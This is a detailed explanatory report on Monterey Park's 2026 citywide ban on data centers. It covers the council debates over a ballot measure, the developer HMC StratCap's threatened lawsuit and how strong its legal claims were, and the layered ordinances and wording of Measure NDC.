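Opponents also distrusted the council. Chu reminded it that four of the five members had voted for Ordinance 2253, the 2024 rules on data centers in Saturn Park. In the ordinance, which Kung attached to an email published by the City of Monterey Park (2026), the council permitted data centers despite finding that they are "generally aesthetically displeasing and provide few public benefits." Balian said he could accept a ballot measure, but suspected Ngo of opportunism for proposing one without publicly opposing data centers.

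Several speakers asked the council to repeal Ordinance 2253 instead. City Attorney Karl Berger advised against it because HMC StratCap had originally applied to build a "data processing facility." He said that after a repeal, the city could have to argue over whether a data center fell into that category. Carrie's version of the repeal largely avoided that problem by keeping a definition of the category.

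Kung thought voters had already settled the matter. In his email, he argued that Measure D of 1998, which barred harmful noise and fumes from the business park, was "still law." Berger told the council that Measure JJ had superseded it in 2020, although the council had kept as much of the old wording as it could in the zoning code.

Carrie's other proposal was a residents' initiative. If 10 percent of registered voters signed it, the council could adopt it without an election campaign. State law would still prevent a later council from repealing it without a public vote, so it offered much of the permanence of a ballot measure with less risk. But it would take time, because volunteers would first have to collect the signatures.

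Brian Merck, who had suggested an election in January, did not share others' fear of one. He doubted that money could decide the vote in a small city where people knew their neighbors. "They have the money, but we have the people," he said. The June result proved him right about public opinion, but it did not test his view of money, because the developer had withdrawn two months earlier and, as Jones acknowledged in April, did not fight the measure.

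The developer and the unions also opposed a ballot measure, because they wanted the environmental impact report first. Ngo took the complaints from both sides as a sign that his proposal was "the right place to have further discussion." But the unions objected because they thought a vote would come too soon, while many residents worried that the measure might fail.

### Why did housing cause trouble?

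Opponents were more united against the other half of Item 9.A, the housing component. Dozens of people sent the council nearly identical letters supporting a ban but asking it to "remove the housing component." A few letters still had the template's "(Your name)" placeholder, and some writers lived in Alhambra, Pasadena or Commerce. The letters came from an organized campaign, but the request was sensible.

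Jacqueline Sun, a Monterey Park resident, wrote that she supported more housing but that it could be divisive, and that not everyone who wanted to ban data centers wanted more homes in Saturn Park. If the measure combined the two, a voter who wanted only the ban would have to accept the housing or reject both. Jones said a combined question would not produce "a true vote."

Ngo and Thomas Wong were worried about empty buildings. Ngo said that 86 percent of Saturn Park had been vacant for seven or eight years, while Wong put the figure at 70 to 80 percent. Wong doubted that offices would return and thought that, without data centers, fairly dense housing was probably one of the few uses that could pay for redevelopment.

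Merck argued that the measure had to include housing, because an empty business park would eventually attract another unpopular project. California also sets each city a target for new homes and requires it to zone enough land for them. Monterey Park's target for 2021 to 2029 is more than 5,000 homes.

The council had a legal reason to ask voters about housing as well. It had allowed some homes in Saturn Park in September 2025, but Berger warned that someone could challenge a broader change for conflicting with the Land Use Element. Voters could remove that risk by amending the element, but they could have done so in a separate measure, so the risk did not justify putting both subjects in one question.

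The council dropped housing before the election. In March, the City of Monterey Park (2026) titled its resolution simply as one "prohibiting data centers."

### What did the council members say?

After the testimony, City Manager Inez Alvarez explained that the item would not put a measure on the ballot. The council would only be asking staff to look into possible measures and bring them back in March. Explaining this four hours earlier would have helped the dozens of people who argued against holding an election.

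The members then gave their views:

- **Ngo** said that the community's feeling was against data centers, but did not state a position of his own.
- **Wong** said he was "all for options" and raised the possibility of a vote in June.
- **Jose Sanchez** was the clearest supporter of a ban. He thought a measure that came from the community would last longer, and wanted the city to address housing too, perhaps elsewhere as well as in Saturn Park.
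- **Henry Lo** said that state law had not caught up with data centers, which left each city to make its own rules. He wanted the council to support SB 978, a state bill to regulate them.
- **Yang** told staff to gather residents' views on the wording, possibly through surveys.

The developer's lawyer, James Pugh, had threatened that afternoon to sue, and he repeated the threat at the microphone. Yang, explaining why she preferred a public vote, told residents that the more power the council gave the community, "the more defensible it is for our city." For her, then, a ballot measure was partly a way to protect the city in court, while opponents had mostly judged it by whether they could win.

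### What did the vote do?

Wong moved to adopt the staff recommendation "with the direction that we've provided," and Sanchez seconded. Nobody restated that direction before the vote, which may be why later accounts differ.

| Account | What the council did |
|---|---|
| Streetsblog LA, February 6 | Approved a motion to draft ballot measure language |
| City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Directs Staff to Explore Options for Permanent Data Center Ban* (2026), February 5 | Told staff to return on March 4 with options, including zoning rules and a possible ballot measure |
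| Timothy Hou, the city's planning director, April 20 | Moved from preparing only zoning rules to preparing a ballot proposition as well |

Hou's account reconciles the other two. Staff would draft a ballot measure, as Streetsblog LA reported, but the council had not committed to using it, and work on zoning continued. Ngo had insisted before the vote that "explore options" was the key phrase, and Berger agreed. The 45-day moratorium remained in force.

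In a letter written before the council's next meeting, resident Fan Wang looked forward to seeing "the final ballot language" on March 4 (City of Monterey Park, *02 18 2026 Written Communications*, 2026).

Wong's suggestion of a June vote also weakened one of the main objections to a ballot measure, because the developer would have about four months to campaign instead of nine. When the council chose June, Bryan Marsh of HMC StratCap complained that the early date "severely degrades our ability to work together," LAist reported.

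## How strong was the threatened lawsuit?

The lawsuit that HMC StratCap threatened on February 4 was weak. The company had no approval to build, its land had many other permitted uses, and a court would probably have treated a citywide ban as an ordinary policy decision. The company had one good precedent, a 1981 case in which a California court struck down a measure that voters had passed to stop an apartment project. But even if the company had won on that ground, it would have needed the council's consent to build.

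### The two letters

James Pugh, the company's lawyer, emailed the council at 3:34 p.m. on the day of the meeting. Karl Berger, the city attorney, replied by about 5 o'clock and complained that the agenda had been public since the week before. The city published both letters together.

Pugh's subject line included the words "Preserving Legal Issues for Record," which partly explains why he raised so many issues. California courts usually consider only objections that someone has already made to the city, so lawyers tend to list every claim they might later bring.

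| Claim | Pugh's argument | Berger's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Members' statements to the press and contacts with opponents showed that they were no longer neutral. | The claim was unfounded, and the council was entitled to consider citywide policy. |
| Taking of property | A ban would be an unconstitutional taking, and long moratoriums alone could be one. | He did not address this. |
| Due process | The council had reversed itself under political pressure, against the evidence and without a fair process. | The company had asked for the delays itself and would get a fair process if the project came back. |
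| Unequal treatment | The ban was aimed at the only company proposing a data center. | The agenda item applied to data centers generally. |

The project needed a development agreement and a zone change. Both are legislative decisions, and Berger also wrote that "judicial interference with such decisions is unlikely."

Pugh conceded part of this at the microphone. "The city has discretion. We recognize that," he said, according to Streetsblog LA, before arguing that the council was abusing that discretion and following "mob rule." He also endorsed a complaint by the night's first speaker, Paul Isozaki, that the city habitually made deals without consulting the public. Isozaki opposed the data center and cited it as an example of such a deal (*City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026*).

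### Was there anything to sue over yet?

A court would have had little to review on February 4. A moratorium was in force, but the project was already on hold at the company's request, with no new hearing date. The council had not rejected the project, and under the agenda item, staff would only draft a ban.

Courts generally wait until a dispute is "ripe," meaning that the government has made a final decision that affects someone. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. City of Turlock* (2006) sets out how this works for land. An owner who objects to the way a rule applies to its property must normally submit a plan, get a decision and ask for a variance, which is an exception to the rule. The court excuses these steps if they would be pointless. An owner who challenges the rule itself doesn't have to take them, but there has to be a rule.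 (The U.S. Supreme Court has since made it easier to bring takings claims in federal court, but it still requires a final decision.)

HMC StratCap could therefore have challenged a ban as soon as the council adopted one, but in February it could only warn the council against adopting it.

### Did the company have a right to build?

A developer with a "vested right" can finish a project even if the city changes the rules. In California, a developer gets this right only after doing substantial work and taking on substantial costs in good faith reliance on a permit that the government has already issued. The leading case is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), in which a developer had spent more than $2 million preparing land on the Orange County coast but had no building permits. The California Supreme Court held that it had no vested right to avoid a new coastal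 permit law.

HMC StratCap had no permits. Its spending on land, plans and consultants did not count toward a vested right to build, because it had spent the money in the hope of approval. On March 4, Berger told the council that the developer did not appear to have a legally vested project, according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers as it braces for possible lawsuit*.

Pugh argued that the city's code already permitted the data center, but according to the city's Ordinance 2270, it did so "only with a development agreement." California's legislature created development agreements a few years after *Avco*, largely so that builders could lock in the existing rules earlier in a project. An agreement would have protected HMC StratCap from a later ban, but the company had twice postponed the council's vote on the project.

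#### The "assurances"

Bryan Marsh's claim that the city had given the company assurances before it bought the land suggests another argument, equitable estoppel, under which a court can sometimes hold a government to what its officials said. The company would have had to show that officials knew the facts and intended the company to rely on their words, and that it did so reasonably and to its detriment. It would also have had to show that the injustice to it outweighed the harm to the public from holding the city to those assurances. California courts rarely apply estoppel against governments in land use cases.

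In the claim LAist reported, Marsh named no official and no specific promise. Staff could not have promised the council's vote in any case, and a company with experienced land use lawyers would have known that.

### Were the council members biased?

In 2001, Los Angeles planning commissioner Tony Lucente wrote an unsigned newsletter article calling a plan for five large houses a "threat to wildlife corridor." Later that month, he joined a 3-1 vote against the project. In *Nasha v. City of L.A.* (2004), the California Court of Appeal threw out that vote because the article created an "unacceptable probability of actual bias." The developer needed concrete evidence of that probability, which the article provided, but did not have to prove that Lucente was in fact biased.

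Pugh used nearly the same words about Monterey Park's council. One of the lawyers he copied on his letter, Rockard Delgadillo, had been the Los Angeles city attorney when the city lost the case.

The *Nasha* rule covers quasi-judicial decisions, which apply the law to the facts of one case, but not legislative decisions, which set general rules on grounds of public policy. Voters expect council members to have opinions about policy and to campaign on them, and people who dislike a general rule can try to vote out the members who passed it. A single applicant has much less political protection, because most voters may be happy to see an unpopular project fail, and so needs decision-makers who will look at the evidence with an open mind.

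In 1980, the California Supreme Court held that rezoning is legislative even when it applies to only a few properties. A citywide ban is much more clearly legislative, so Mayor Elizabeth Yang and Jose Sanchez, the two members Pugh accused of bias, were free to speak against data centers and then vote for a ban.

The claim would have been much stronger if the council had rejected the Saturn Street project itself. Pugh said the project combined legislative and quasi-judicial decisions. He was probably right, because Saturn Park's rules required a conditional use permit for a lot larger than an acre, and decisions on such permits are normally quasi-judicial.

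Courts have overturned council decisions on permits because of a single member's conduct. The California Court of Appeal (2015) did so in a Newport Beach case about a restaurant that wanted a patio cover, later weekend hours and dancing. JD Supra describes a 2020 case, *Petrovich Development Company v. City of Sacramento*, in which a council member had helped organize the votes against a gas station. The court said that council members must be "neutral and unbiased" when they act as judges.

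In January, Yang said she would not vote for something that would hurt her family. At a permit hearing, the developer could have argued that this showed she had already decided, which could have caused the city trouble in a case like these.

Even so, the usual remedy is a new hearing. The judges in *Nasha* ordered one before an impartial panel and did not approve the houses. Monterey Park might have lacked enough council members to hold one. If Yang and Sanchez were excluded and Thomas Wong also stepped aside because he worked for Southern California Edison, only two of the five members would have remained, less than a quorum. However, California law can let a disqualified member take part when a body could not otherwise act.

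### Was the process unfair or arbitrary?

Procedural due process requires notice and a fair hearing before the government deprives someone of a right. It does not apply to legislative acts, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Nasha*. Another problem for HMC StratCap was that a company usually has no right to an approval the council is free to refuse.

The facts did little to support the company's case either. Pugh wrote that the city had privately "coerced and baited" the company, but he gave no examples. Berger answered by quoting from Pugh's own letters, in which the company asked for two postponements and volunteered for the full environmental study.

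Substantive due process forbids arbitrary government action even when the procedure is fair. Pugh had better evidence for this claim. City staff had concluded as recently as November that the project would have no significant environmental effects, and the main change since then was that the opposition had grown.

But a zoning law has to meet only a low standard in court. Under the California Court of Appeal's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. City of Turlock* (2006), the state counterpart of the federal case, a court upholds such a law if it is "fairly debatable" that the law bears a reasonable relation to the general welfare. Monterey Park could have pointed to the diesel exhaust that its study left out and the narrow margin on noise. It could also have argued that a building with about 26 workers was a poor use of nearly 16 acres in a business park meant to provide jobs. Reasonable people could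 disagree with all of these arguments, but the council would still win under this test because the arguments only have to be debatable.

Elected officials are not acting arbitrarily when they change their minds because voters are angry. The voters' anger, which Pugh called "mob rule," is a normal way for a council to learn what its constituents want when it makes a legislative decision.

### Would a ban have taken the company's property?

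The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, even if the owner keeps the land. Federal courts apply one test to a rule that leaves land with no economic use and another to a rule that only lowers its value.

#### A total loss of use

Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking. Monterey Park's ban fell far short of this at the Saturn Street property. The city still allowed offices, research laboratories, light manufacturing, restaurants and buildings that combined homes with businesses there, as well as a hotel with a conditional use permit.

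The council had added to the list in September 2025, nine months after the company bought the land. It also appears to have dropped the zone's general limit on floor area then, which would have made some of these uses more valuable.

The company's own statements would have hurt its case by making it hard to claim that the land had no use. In March, Marsh urged the city to work with it on "alternative land uses." When the company withdrew, Chris Maher, DigiCo's interim chief executive, wrote of finding "productive land uses" for the property, as CoStar reported.

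The company could have replied that the permitted uses were not viable in practice, because its building had been empty since 2016 and much of Saturn Park was vacant. But the ban did not cause the weak office market, and *Lucas* does not guarantee an owner a profitable project.

#### A partial loss of value

Courts decide most takings claims under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges weigh the rule's economic effect on the owner, how far it upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

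The ban's economic effect would have to be severe. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), which courts still cite, the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that closed a working brickyard. The owner said the ordinance cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of more than 92 percent. HMC Capital paid $39 million for 1977 Saturn Street, according to Bisnow. Even a 75 percent loss would mean the land was worth no more than $9.75 million, or about $14 a square foot, for any use other than a data center. That would be very cheap for a large site beside a freeway in Los Angeles County.

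The claim is weaker still because the company had agreed to pay an extra $10 million if it won approval. The $39 million was therefore the price of the land with no guarantee of a data center, and the ban took away only the chance to build one.

The company had a stronger argument about its expectations, because the favorable draft study and the new rules on data centers both came before the purchase. They gave the company good reason to expect a serious hearing, but not to count on approval, because the same rules gave the council a veto.

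Under *Penn Central*, courts also consider the character of the government's action, and a rule about what owners may build is much less likely to be a taking than a physical occupation of land. HMC StratCap could have argued that this rule put the whole burden on one owner for the benefit of everyone else. That was its best argument under the test, but it probably would not have made up for the company's weakness on the other factors.

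#### The moratorium

The Supreme Court's decision in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) weakened Pugh's claim that long moratoriums could be takings by themselves. Landowners at Lake Tahoe had been unable to build for 32 months. The Court refused to treat the delay as an automatic taking and said that courts should use the *Penn Central* test. But it suggested that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

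Even with its extension, Monterey Park's moratorium was due to last exactly one year. Pugh complained of repeated moratoriums, but the city's earlier one, in the summer of 2024, began before the company owned the land.

### Was the company a "class of one"?

The Constitution's equal protection clause usually concerns groups, but a single person can also bring a claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village would connect a homeowner to its water supply only if she gave up a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. She said officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case go ahead. Someone in her position must show that the government intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar situation, with no rational basis.

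Pugh clearly drafted his letter with *Olech* in mind. He accused the council of "ill will," "vindictive action" and "illegitimate animus," phrases that Justice Stephen Breyer quoted in a separate opinion in that case.

The claim depends on a comparison with someone who was treated better, and HMC StratCap had difficulty finding one. Olech had neighbors who had received a better deal, but HMC StratCap was the only company with a data center proposal, so it had no rival to point to. Pugh nevertheless took the lack of other proposals as proof that the city was singling out his client.

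The company could instead have compared itself with other kinds of business, as Wal-Mart did after Turlock, California, banned very large discount stores with grocery departments. Wal-Mart argued that warehouse clubs and shopping centers caused similar traffic but remained legal. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument. It said that a council could rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data," and that the council's motives were irrelevant unless the law affected a fundamental right or a group such as a racial minority.

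Pugh argued that a company can still win by showing that the official reason is only a pretext. Federal courts in California have accepted that argument in some cases, mainly ones about how officials applied an existing rule to one person. The argument is much harder to make against a general law. State courts are also lenient toward such laws. In 2007 the California Supreme Court upheld a Hanford zoning law that let large department stores sell some furniture in a district where smaller shops could not.

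The council's draft measure in March would have banned only data centers on an acre or more, but members had that limit removed before the vote, CALÓ News reported. Residents saw the limit as a loophole. It was also a legal risk, because a ban that spared smaller data centers would have looked more like one aimed at HMC StratCap's.

### Can a citywide ban unlawfully target one project?

The developer's best precedent came from Costa Mesa, in Orange County. After more than 18 months of planning and over 30 public hearings, the city approved 127 houses and 539 apartments on a 50-acre site. A homeowners' association then collected signatures for an initiative to allow only single-family houses there and on two neighboring properties. Voters passed it in March 1978 by 4,295 votes to 3,901.

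In *Arnel Development Co. v. City of Costa Mesa* (1981), the California Court of Appeal struck down the initiative as "arbitrary and discriminatory." Nothing important had changed since the city approved the project, and the official ballot argument attacked the development by name, which made the initiative's purpose plain. The court also found that the initiative made no attempt to balance the neighbors' interests against the region's need for housing, although the city was short 6,000 homes for people with low and moderate incomes.

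The case also undermines Yang's argument that a public vote would make the city's position "more defensible." According to the California Court of Appeal, a city's voters have no more power over zoning than its council does, so they could not lawfully single out one property if the council could not.

Monterey Park had some of the same problems as Costa Mesa. The council had renewed its rules allowing data centers only five months earlier. Its January moratorium seems at first to have covered only Saturn Park, and the February agenda item paired a citywide ban with housing in the same business park. Berger's insistence that none of this was about the Saturn Street project was hard to believe.

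But he did not need to prove that. Turlock's ban was also a response to one project, and both state and federal courts upheld it. Wal-Mart said city staff had encouraged its plans, and it bought land in July 2003. Unions and local supermarkets began lobbying the council the next month. In September, the council voted unanimously to have a ban drafted, and it gave the ban final approval in January 2004.

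The California Court of Appeal ruled in 2006 that a law does not unlawfully target a company just because that company is the first to be affected. Otherwise, a city could never respond to a new kind of development that it first learned about from an application. The judges wrote that local governments need "the flexibility to react to specific proposals." They looked at what the ordinance said and refused to examine the council's motives. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wal-Mart Loses Appeal to High Court*.

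| | Costa Mesa | Turlock | Monterey Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covered | About 68 acres on three properties | All discount superstores in the city | All data centers in the city |
| The project when the law passed | Approved | No formal application | Application withdrawn |
| Who passed the law | Voters | Council | Council, then voters |
| Effect outside the city | Less housing in a region that needed it | None that Wal-Mart could prove | Never tested in court |
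| Result | Struck down | Upheld | No known lawsuit |

Monterey Park's case looks much more like Turlock's. The ban applied to every property in the city, including the Marketplace area, where a 2023 plan had expressly allowed data centers. It therefore changed the rules for owners unconnected to HMC StratCap and would stop future developers as well.

HMC StratCap had a better case than Wal-Mart in two respects. It had filed an application long before anyone proposed a ban, and the city had published a study in the project's favor. Turlock's council had built a stronger record than Monterey Park's, with studies from several other places on the traffic and store closures that superstores cause. Monterey Park would have been wise to collect similar evidence about data centers and to keep the Saturn Street project out of its official ballot arguments.

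The company might also have argued that the ban harmed the wider region, as Costa Mesa's initiative had. Los Angeles needs data centers, and few sites near it have so much power available. But *Arnel* involved a housing shortage that the state had declared a matter of statewide importance. The company would have needed evidence that losing one city's sites made a real difference to people elsewhere.

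Lawyers on the city's side knew *Arnel* well because their firm, Burke, Williams & Sorensen, had helped defend Costa Mesa in the case. Berger (2026) wrote to a resident about the measure on the firm's behalf in *Response to Carsten*.

### What could the company have won?

The developer in Costa Mesa already had an approved project, so winning in court put it much closer to building. HMC StratCap had no approved project. If a judge had struck down the ban, the old rules would have returned, and they would still have let the council refuse a development agreement. All five members had voted for a ban by then.

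A lawsuit would also have been slow. Wal-Mart sued in February 2004 and lost its state appeal in April 2006. The Costa Mesa case lasted more than three years and went to the California Supreme Court along the way. HMC StratCap would have had to hold an empty property during its own suit while its investors waited for a data center that might never open.

Money was the more realistic goal. A successful takings claim leads to compensation, and federal civil rights law can provide damages and attorney's fees. But both claims were weaker than the claim based on *Arnel*.

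The threat may still have made sense as a way to get the council to negotiate. Defending even a weak case costs a city money, and Pugh warned that discovery and depositions would expose officials' private communications. In February, the council took the risk seriously enough to ask staff how to stop data centers without ending up in court, according to Bisnow.

### The city's own threats

Berger warned that if the company sued for damages, the city would seek its legal costs under section 1038 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. That section lets a public agency recover its costs, including attorney's fees, from someone who sues without reasonable cause or good faith. It mainly covers damages claims under state law, and a weak claim can still have reasonable cause. HMC StratCap could probably have used *Arnel* to show reasonable cause for at least part of its case.

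He also accused the company of trying to "chill" officials' right to discuss data centers, and cited the state's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP is a lawsuit meant to silence someone who speaks on a public issue. The law lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out such a claim early, and the person suing must then show a realistic chance of winning. A defendant who succeeds can recover attorney's fees.

The law might have protected Yang and Sanchez if the company had sued them over their statements. It would have been less useful against a challenge to the ban itself, because California courts do not generally treat a city's adoption of a law as protected speech. It also does not apply to federal claims in federal court, where the company could have taken most of its case.

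Berger said that the company had threatened to sue several times and that by March 4 his office had "come up with a litigation strategy," CALÓ News reported. Part of the strategy, which he called his "belt, suspenders and girdle approach," was to have several bans at once. The council put a measure on the ballot, ordered a separate ordinance and extended the moratorium, so that if a court struck down one, the others might survive.

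He also said that the council had authorized him to sue HMC StratCap if the company sued first. LAist did not report what the city would have sued for. The city might have asked a state judge to declare the ban valid, which could have given it a say in where the case was heard. The California Supreme Court allowed a similar suit in *City of Cotati v. Cashman* (2002), after owners of mobile home parks challenged a city's rent control law in federal court. The owners called the city's suit a SLAPP, but the court disagreed.

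### Did the company ever sue?

HMC StratCap does not appear to have filed a lawsuit. When it withdrew its application on March 31, it said it would not fight the ballot measure, according to LAist.

The deadline for the most promising kind of challenge has probably passed. An owner generally has 90 days to contest a zoning decision in state court, and that period ended in July for the urgency ordinance of April 20. A federal civil rights claim against the ordinance could remain possible until April 2028, because such claims have a two-year limit in California. The company would then have to explain how the ban prevented it from building a data center when it had given up the project three weeks before the ban was adopted.

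## Why was a ballot measure needed, and what exactly does the ban forbid?

The council could on its own ban data centers through zoning, but only the voters could put the ban into the Land Use Element, where a later council cannot remove it. The ban covers data centers of any size, anywhere in Monterey Park. Ordinary server rooms are still legal because the council wrote an exception for them into the zoning code. The ballot measure, Measure NDC, has no such exception, and adding one would require another election.

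### Why couldn't the council do it alone?

Even before Monterey Park's voters passed Measure JJ in November 2020, adopting or amending the city's Land Use Element required their approval. The *City Attorney's Impartial Analysis Measure II* states this rule for an earlier version of the element, which voters rejected in March 2020. The *City Attorney's Impartial Analysis Measure JJ* repeats it for the version that passed.

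Similarly, under state Elections Code section 9217, only voters can repeal or amend an ordinance that voters have adopted, unless the ordinance provides another way.

The council could still ban data centers through zoning. In Saturn Park, the code already prohibited any use it did not list, as the copy on Zoneomics shows, so the council could have banned data centers there just by deleting them from the code. But City Attorney Karl Berger told the council in March that the Land Use Element also had to change to ensure a citywide ban took effect, CALÓ News reported.

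Amending the general plan was probably more cautious than the law required. Zoning has to agree with the plan, but the plan did not entitle anyone to build a data center. Still, it designated Saturn Park for innovation and technology, and a developer could have argued that a ban on data centers contradicted this until the amendment removed that argument.

The stronger reason for a public vote was that residents did not trust the council to keep its own ban. Dave Jones, the District 5 resident, said in April that council members had voted for data centers before and "could just as easily vote for them again" (*MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026*). Amy Wong, a co-founder of SGV Progressive Action, said after the election that future councils could not overturn the ban, according to Governing.

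She was right about councils, but a court could still strike the ban down, and the state legislature could pass a law overriding local bans, even voter-approved ones.

### What did the council vote for on March 4?

In four unanimous votes that night, the council put the measure on the June ballot, extended the moratorium to January 21, 2027, told staff to prepare a zoning ban on data centers for April, and authorized Berger to take legal action to protect those decisions. The meeting ran so late that Berger later said the ballot vote happened on Wednesday "or Thursday morning."

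The council also set aside $210,000 for the election and $100,000 for an expected lawsuit, according to *Monterey Park, California*, a website with machine-generated summaries of council meetings. The election money was about 4 percent of the $5 million the developer had promised the city each year.

Many residents had asked for more than one kind of ban. The day before the meeting, several sent a form letter calling for a "belt and suspenders" approach, which the city published with Shen's letter about health. They argued that a moratorium would expire and that a ballot measure would leave the city unprotected until after the election and any lawsuits. Berger used nearly the same phrase at the meeting, as Huang reported in *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*.

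The same letter asked the council not to rush a weak measure onto the June ballot, and to have the measure change specific sections of the municipal code. The council kept the June date and left the code changes to a separate ordinance, timed to take effect with the measure.

### What would each layer have protected?

| Layer | When it took effect | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | January 21, 2026, extended on March 4 | The council, or it expires on January 21, 2027 |
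| Urgency ordinance | April 20 | The council |
| Ordinance 2278, the regular version | 30 days after the council adopted it on May 6 | The council |
| Measure NDC | Ten days after the council certified the election | Voters |
| Ordinance 2279, which carries out Measure NDC | With Measure NDC | The council, but its zoning must still agree with the measure |

The council adopted the moratorium under Government Code section 65858, which requires four of the council's five votes and a finding of an immediate threat. The first period can last only 45 days. After a public hearing, a council can extend it by ten months and 15 days, and later by one more year. Monterey Park approved the first extension three days before the moratorium would have expired. The city could have kept the moratorium in place until January 2028 at the latest.

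It was also the layer most open to a legal challenge. The council had told staff not to accept or process applications, but in 1999 a California appeals court had ruled, in a case brought by a building industry group, that section 65858 allows a city to withhold approvals but not to stop processing applications. HMC StratCap could have used that ruling to restart its environmental review, but not to get the project approved.

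The April ordinances protected the city in case the moratorium failed. The council passed the same ban as both an urgency ordinance and a regular ordinance because each had a different weakness. A court can throw out an urgency ordinance if there was no real emergency. The regular ordinance, Ordinance 2278, needed no emergency but did not take effect until June 5, three days after the election. Without the urgency ordinance, the city would have had only the moratorium until then.

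If voters had rejected Measure NDC, Ordinance 2278 would have stayed in force, but council members might well have repealed a ban that their own voters had just turned down. If voters approved the measure and a court later struck it down, the ordinance would also survive, because Measure NDC restores the earlier code if the whole measure is invalid. In March, that would have meant returning to rules that allowed data centers, but once the council adopted its own ban, it meant returning to that ban.

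The public vote gave the ordinances some protection. If a judge had found that banning data centers conflicted with the general plan, the amended plan would have resolved the conflict.

These layers protected the ban well against procedural mistakes, such as a missing finding or a bad notice, but much less against objections to its substance. If a court had found that the city was unlawfully singling out HMC StratCap, the same reasoning could have applied to every layer.

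### What did voters approve?

The ballot question was whether to add a citywide ban on data centers to the general plan. The ban's stated purposes were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to prevent "impacts to electricity and water rates." The ban would continue "until ended by voters."

This wording favored the measure. California's Elections Code requires a ballot question to be impartial, but this one presented the supporters' main arguments as the ban's purposes. Voters could easily have taken those arguments as established facts, although the case against the Saturn Street project on water was weak. Crystal Lee, a resident canvassing for the measure, told the council that voters also found the question confusing, since they had to vote yes if they wanted no data centers.

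The measure itself adds a short passage to the Land Use Element, which the City of Monterey Park attached to its March resolution. A data center under this passage has four features:

- It is a building, a group of structures or a "dedicated space within a building."
- It houses "a large group of networked computer systems" for storing and processing data.
- It serves "off-site and on-site users."
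- Its purpose is the "remote storage, processing, or distribution of large amounts of data."

The words "dedicated space" stop a developer from putting a data center on one floor of an office building and calling the whole building an office. The measure does not define "large" for either the computers or the data. The Saturn Street project, with 3,584 server cabinets, was clearly large, but whether twenty cabinets in a basement would count is open to argument.

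The phrase "off-site and on-site users" is also awkward. Read literally, it would exempt a data center that served only off-site customers, as most commercial ones do. A court is unlikely to read it that way, because the exemption would defeat the point of the measure and the text calls for a broad reading that serves its purposes.

Most of the other provisions are defensive. If a judge strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, and the measure urges the council to repair and reenact whatever was lost. Under another provision, if a rival measure on the same ballot had also passed, the one with more votes would have prevailed wherever the two conflicted. This would have mattered if the developer had qualified a measure of its own.

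The city seems to have reused an older document for part of the measure's text. The provision on repairing the measure refers at the end to the "imposition of the tax," but Measure NDC has no tax. The mistake is harmless, though correcting it would require another election.

#### The exemption for small sites

The draft that went to the council on March 4 had a narrower definition. It covered only facilities "located on one or more acres of land" and exempted data processing facilities on smaller sites if they were incidental to another main use. Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* describes this draft, which did not appear on the ballot. The City of Monterey Park's official *Notice of Election* (2026) gives the definition without a minimum acreage.

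Residents spotted the problem with the one-acre minimum before the meeting. Bryant Phan, a District 3 resident who worked in the utility sector, fully supported the zoning ban and the longer moratorium, but he gave the ballot measure only "conditional support" because of the minimum. He was right to object, because under the draft a building on slightly less than an acre would not have counted as a data center, however many computers it held.

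Before voting, the council removed the one-acre minimum and the exemption for incidental data processing. The exemption was sensibly meant to leave ordinary businesses alone, and the council could have kept it while dropping only the acreage minimum.

On March 5, a lawyer named Douglas Carstens asked for further changes to the ballot measure's wording. Berger (2026) replied on March 6, in *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition*, that the deadline for the June ballot was that day. State law requires at least 88 days between a council's order for such an election and the vote, and June 2 was exactly 88 days away. Berger invited Carstens to comment on the zoning ban in April instead.

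Waiting until November would have left more time for the wording, but it would also have meant the longer campaign that opponents feared.

### What did the council pass in April?

The three ordinances of April 20 make nearly the same changes to the municipal code. Timothy Hou, the planning director, explained that they:

- ban data centers citywide;
- declare them a public nuisance;
- remove both "data center" and "data processing facility" from Saturn Park's rules, along with the provisions on development agreements;
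- remove data centers from the Marketplace Specific Plan;
- allow server rooms that serve a lawful main use.

Measure NDC does not mention data processing facilities by name, a gap that worried opponents and that the ordinances closed. An office zone outside Saturn Park also still listed these facilities. Hou said the ban would have made that listing "moot," but the council deleted it anyway.

The council adopted the two regular ordinances on May 6 without discussion, as part of a list of routine items, according to *City Council Meeting, May 6, 2026* (2026). No member asked to consider them separately, although meetings had been packed for the previous five months.

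#### The nuisance declaration

A public nuisance is something that harms the community as a whole, such as a building full of rotting garbage. California cities can declare by ordinance what counts as one and then remove it at the owner's expense.

The council dealt with an ordinary enforcement case at the same May 6 meeting. Neighbors had complained since 2023 about trash and overgrown plants at a house on West Andrix Street. After several notices and a hearing, the city got a warrant and cleaned up the yard in January 2026. The council voted to let staff record a notice charging the cost to the property. The city could use similar powers to shut down an illegal data center.

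Hrag Balian, who helped found the campaign, defended the label by asking the council to imagine a car whose slowest speed was 80 miles an hour. The city would have to ban the car, he argued, because it could never obey the city's speed limits. He said large data centers were like that car because they could not run quietly or cleanly.

The analogy works only if no data center can meet the city's limits. The Saturn Street project nearly met the noise limit even in its unfinished design, and a much smaller building with quieter fans could probably have met it easily. The ordinances treat both as nuisances. A council is allowed to make such a broad rule, but the reason for it is convenience as much as harm, because a flat ban is easier to enforce than limits on each building's noise and exhaust.

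#### The retroactive date

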